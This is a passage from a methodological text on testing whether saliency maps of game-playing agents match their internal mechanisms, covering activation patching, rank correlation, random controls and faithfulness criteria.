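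4. Make maps with every setting under comparison. If the reference helps to choose a setting, test that setting on states that played no part in the choice, and preferably on a second agent as well.
5. Include random maps and maps of networks with randomised weights. Neither should match the reference.
6. Report the results for all the settings, including the worst.

Step 3 can use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. The researcher runs the agent on the original input I and on an altered input I′, then runs it on I′ again with the internal variable restored to its value from the first run. The effect that passes through the variable is:

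effect = output(I′ with the variable restored) − output(I′)

Suppose altering a square lowers the output from 5 to 2, and restoring the variable raises it to 4.4. Then 2.4 of the 3-point drop passes through the variable. A saliency map would also include the remaining 0.6, which reaches the output by other routes. If the effect through those routes is large, the map may differ from the reference without being wrong.

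The alterations in step 3 should be changes the game allows, such as moving a box. If they use the same replacement value as the map, their results will agree with the map partly because of that shared value. Insertion scores have the same problem.

This invented example compares two settings on one Sokoban state with five regions.

| Region | Reference rank | Rank with setting A | Rank with setting B |
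|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Box | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Wall on the other route | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Second box | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Far corner | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With d as the difference between a region's two ranks and n regions, Spearman's rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For setting A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For setting B, they add up to 22, and the correlation is −0.1. Setting A is closer to the reference, but its ranking puts the wrong region first.

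One state isn't enough to choose a setting. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, and 5 of those reach a correlation of at least 0.9. If all 4,918 settings in the Atari search had produced random rankings, about 205 of them would have reached 0.9 on a single state. Over 100 independent states, the average correlation for random rankings would have a standard error of only 0.05, so an average of 0.9 would be practically impossible by chance.

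*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a suitable control to test circuits in language models, which are small sets of connections that may carry out a task. It compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. For saliency maps, the random versions should have patches of the same size and shape as those in the real maps.

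### Agreement and validity

The procedure tests mechanism match. A recent definition of faithfulness sets a different standard. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions, for a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance ξ:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
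- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, either by including them or by explicitly regularising the model for them.

The observed and predicted changes in the output agree if |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict.

An occlusion map automatically meets the first condition for the patches used to make it, because each score is the observed change. The condition is harder to meet when the set includes other interventions. In the chess example with two knights protecting the same square, each may score zero, so the map predicts that removing both will have no effect. If removing both lowers the move's value by 3, the map fails for any tolerance below 3. Many maps can't be used to make such predictions, because squared scores don't show the direction of a change and normalised maps have lost the original units.

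Validity is harder to achieve for an agent that has already been trained. Ordinary training includes no blurred balls or grey squares, so maps made with them fail the condition, however well the scores predict the agent's response. Madsen and colleagues make the same criticism of perturbation methods for ordinary language models. They instead hide random words during training, so that the model learns what a missing word means. An agent could similarly learn from partly hidden frames. But this would change the agent, and Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from further training than from building the condition in from the start.

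For an agent that is already trained, the practical alternative is to use only changes that lead to states like those it met in training. Moving a box in Sokoban usually does, and covering the ball in Pong with black may too. This restriction leaves fewer possible interventions, so some questions about single pixels have no valid answer.

Neither condition establishes that a map matches the agent's internal mechanism. Two agents with the same training data and the same outputs will both pass or both fail, even if one stores a route and the other doesn't. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with identical performance can have very different mechanisms. For what they call inherent interpretability, they add further conditions, including that the variables in the explanation must take part in computing the output. Input pixels meet that condition trivially, but showing that a path channel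 meets it requires interventions.

### Interventions have settings too

The reference also depends on settings, because someone has to choose what replaces an activation and which output to measure. In the maze study, Mini and colleagues tuned the size of their edits to steer the agent as well as possible. If the reference changes with such choices, comparing maps with it only replaces the problem of choosing settings for the map with that of choosing settings for the reference.

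Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the way a prompt is altered can change which parts of a network appear important. They altered a prompt about the Eiffel Tower either by adding strong random noise to the network's representation of the name or by replacing the name with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. In tests of factual recall, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as with replacement. In a second task, where the model had to work out which person received an object, the two methods identified different components as important.

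The choice of output to measure also affected the results. With name replacement, measuring the probability of the right answer identified only one of two components known to work against that answer, while measuring the difference between two logits identified both. Zhang and Nanda recommend realistic replacements and logit differences. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms, but call their evidence tentative.

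Patching in realistic activations from another input can reveal only the parts of the mechanism that differ between the two inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), each pair of code prompts used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the network that copied the name. In Sokoban, patching between two levels with the same walls would miss the walls' influence. Replacing activations with their average gave more complete circuits, but averages can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Setting activations to zero has a similar weakness, since zero is an arbitrary value to the network (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

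Repeating an intervention with several replacements shows how much the result depends on them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used zeros, averages, activations from other inputs and random noise in a search for backup components, which take over when others fail. Switching off one component at a time identified the backups with an area under the curve of 0.603 to 0.753, depending on the replacement. A ranking that takes account of other components being switched off was far less sensitive to the replacement, scoring 0.941 to 0.974. The first method did poorly with all four replacements because it doesn't account for components that can stand in for one another.

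Agreement between different kinds of evidence is more persuasive than agreement between results from different replacement values. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the Sokoban agent's future moves from its path channels, erased the channels, wrote new plans into them and read the weights that connect them. Reading weights requires no replacement value, and writing a plan produces a specific new action, which general damage to the network would rarely do. All four methods support the view that these channels hold the plan, but they don't show how much each square of the level contributes to it, so the reference ranking still needs testing with more than one kind of alteration.

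Agents built with a known mechanism avoid some of this uncertainty. The planted hint pixels fixed in advance what an agent would rely on, and an attention bottleneck fixes where information can pass. A researcher could go further and set a small network's weights by hand, so every step of its computation is known. If a map fails on such a network, an unknown circuit can't explain the failure. Passing is weaker evidence, because trained agents may spread a computation over many redundant channels, as the maze network does. Hand-built agents are therefore best for ruling out bad settings, and settings that pass still need testing on a trained agent such as the Sokoban one.
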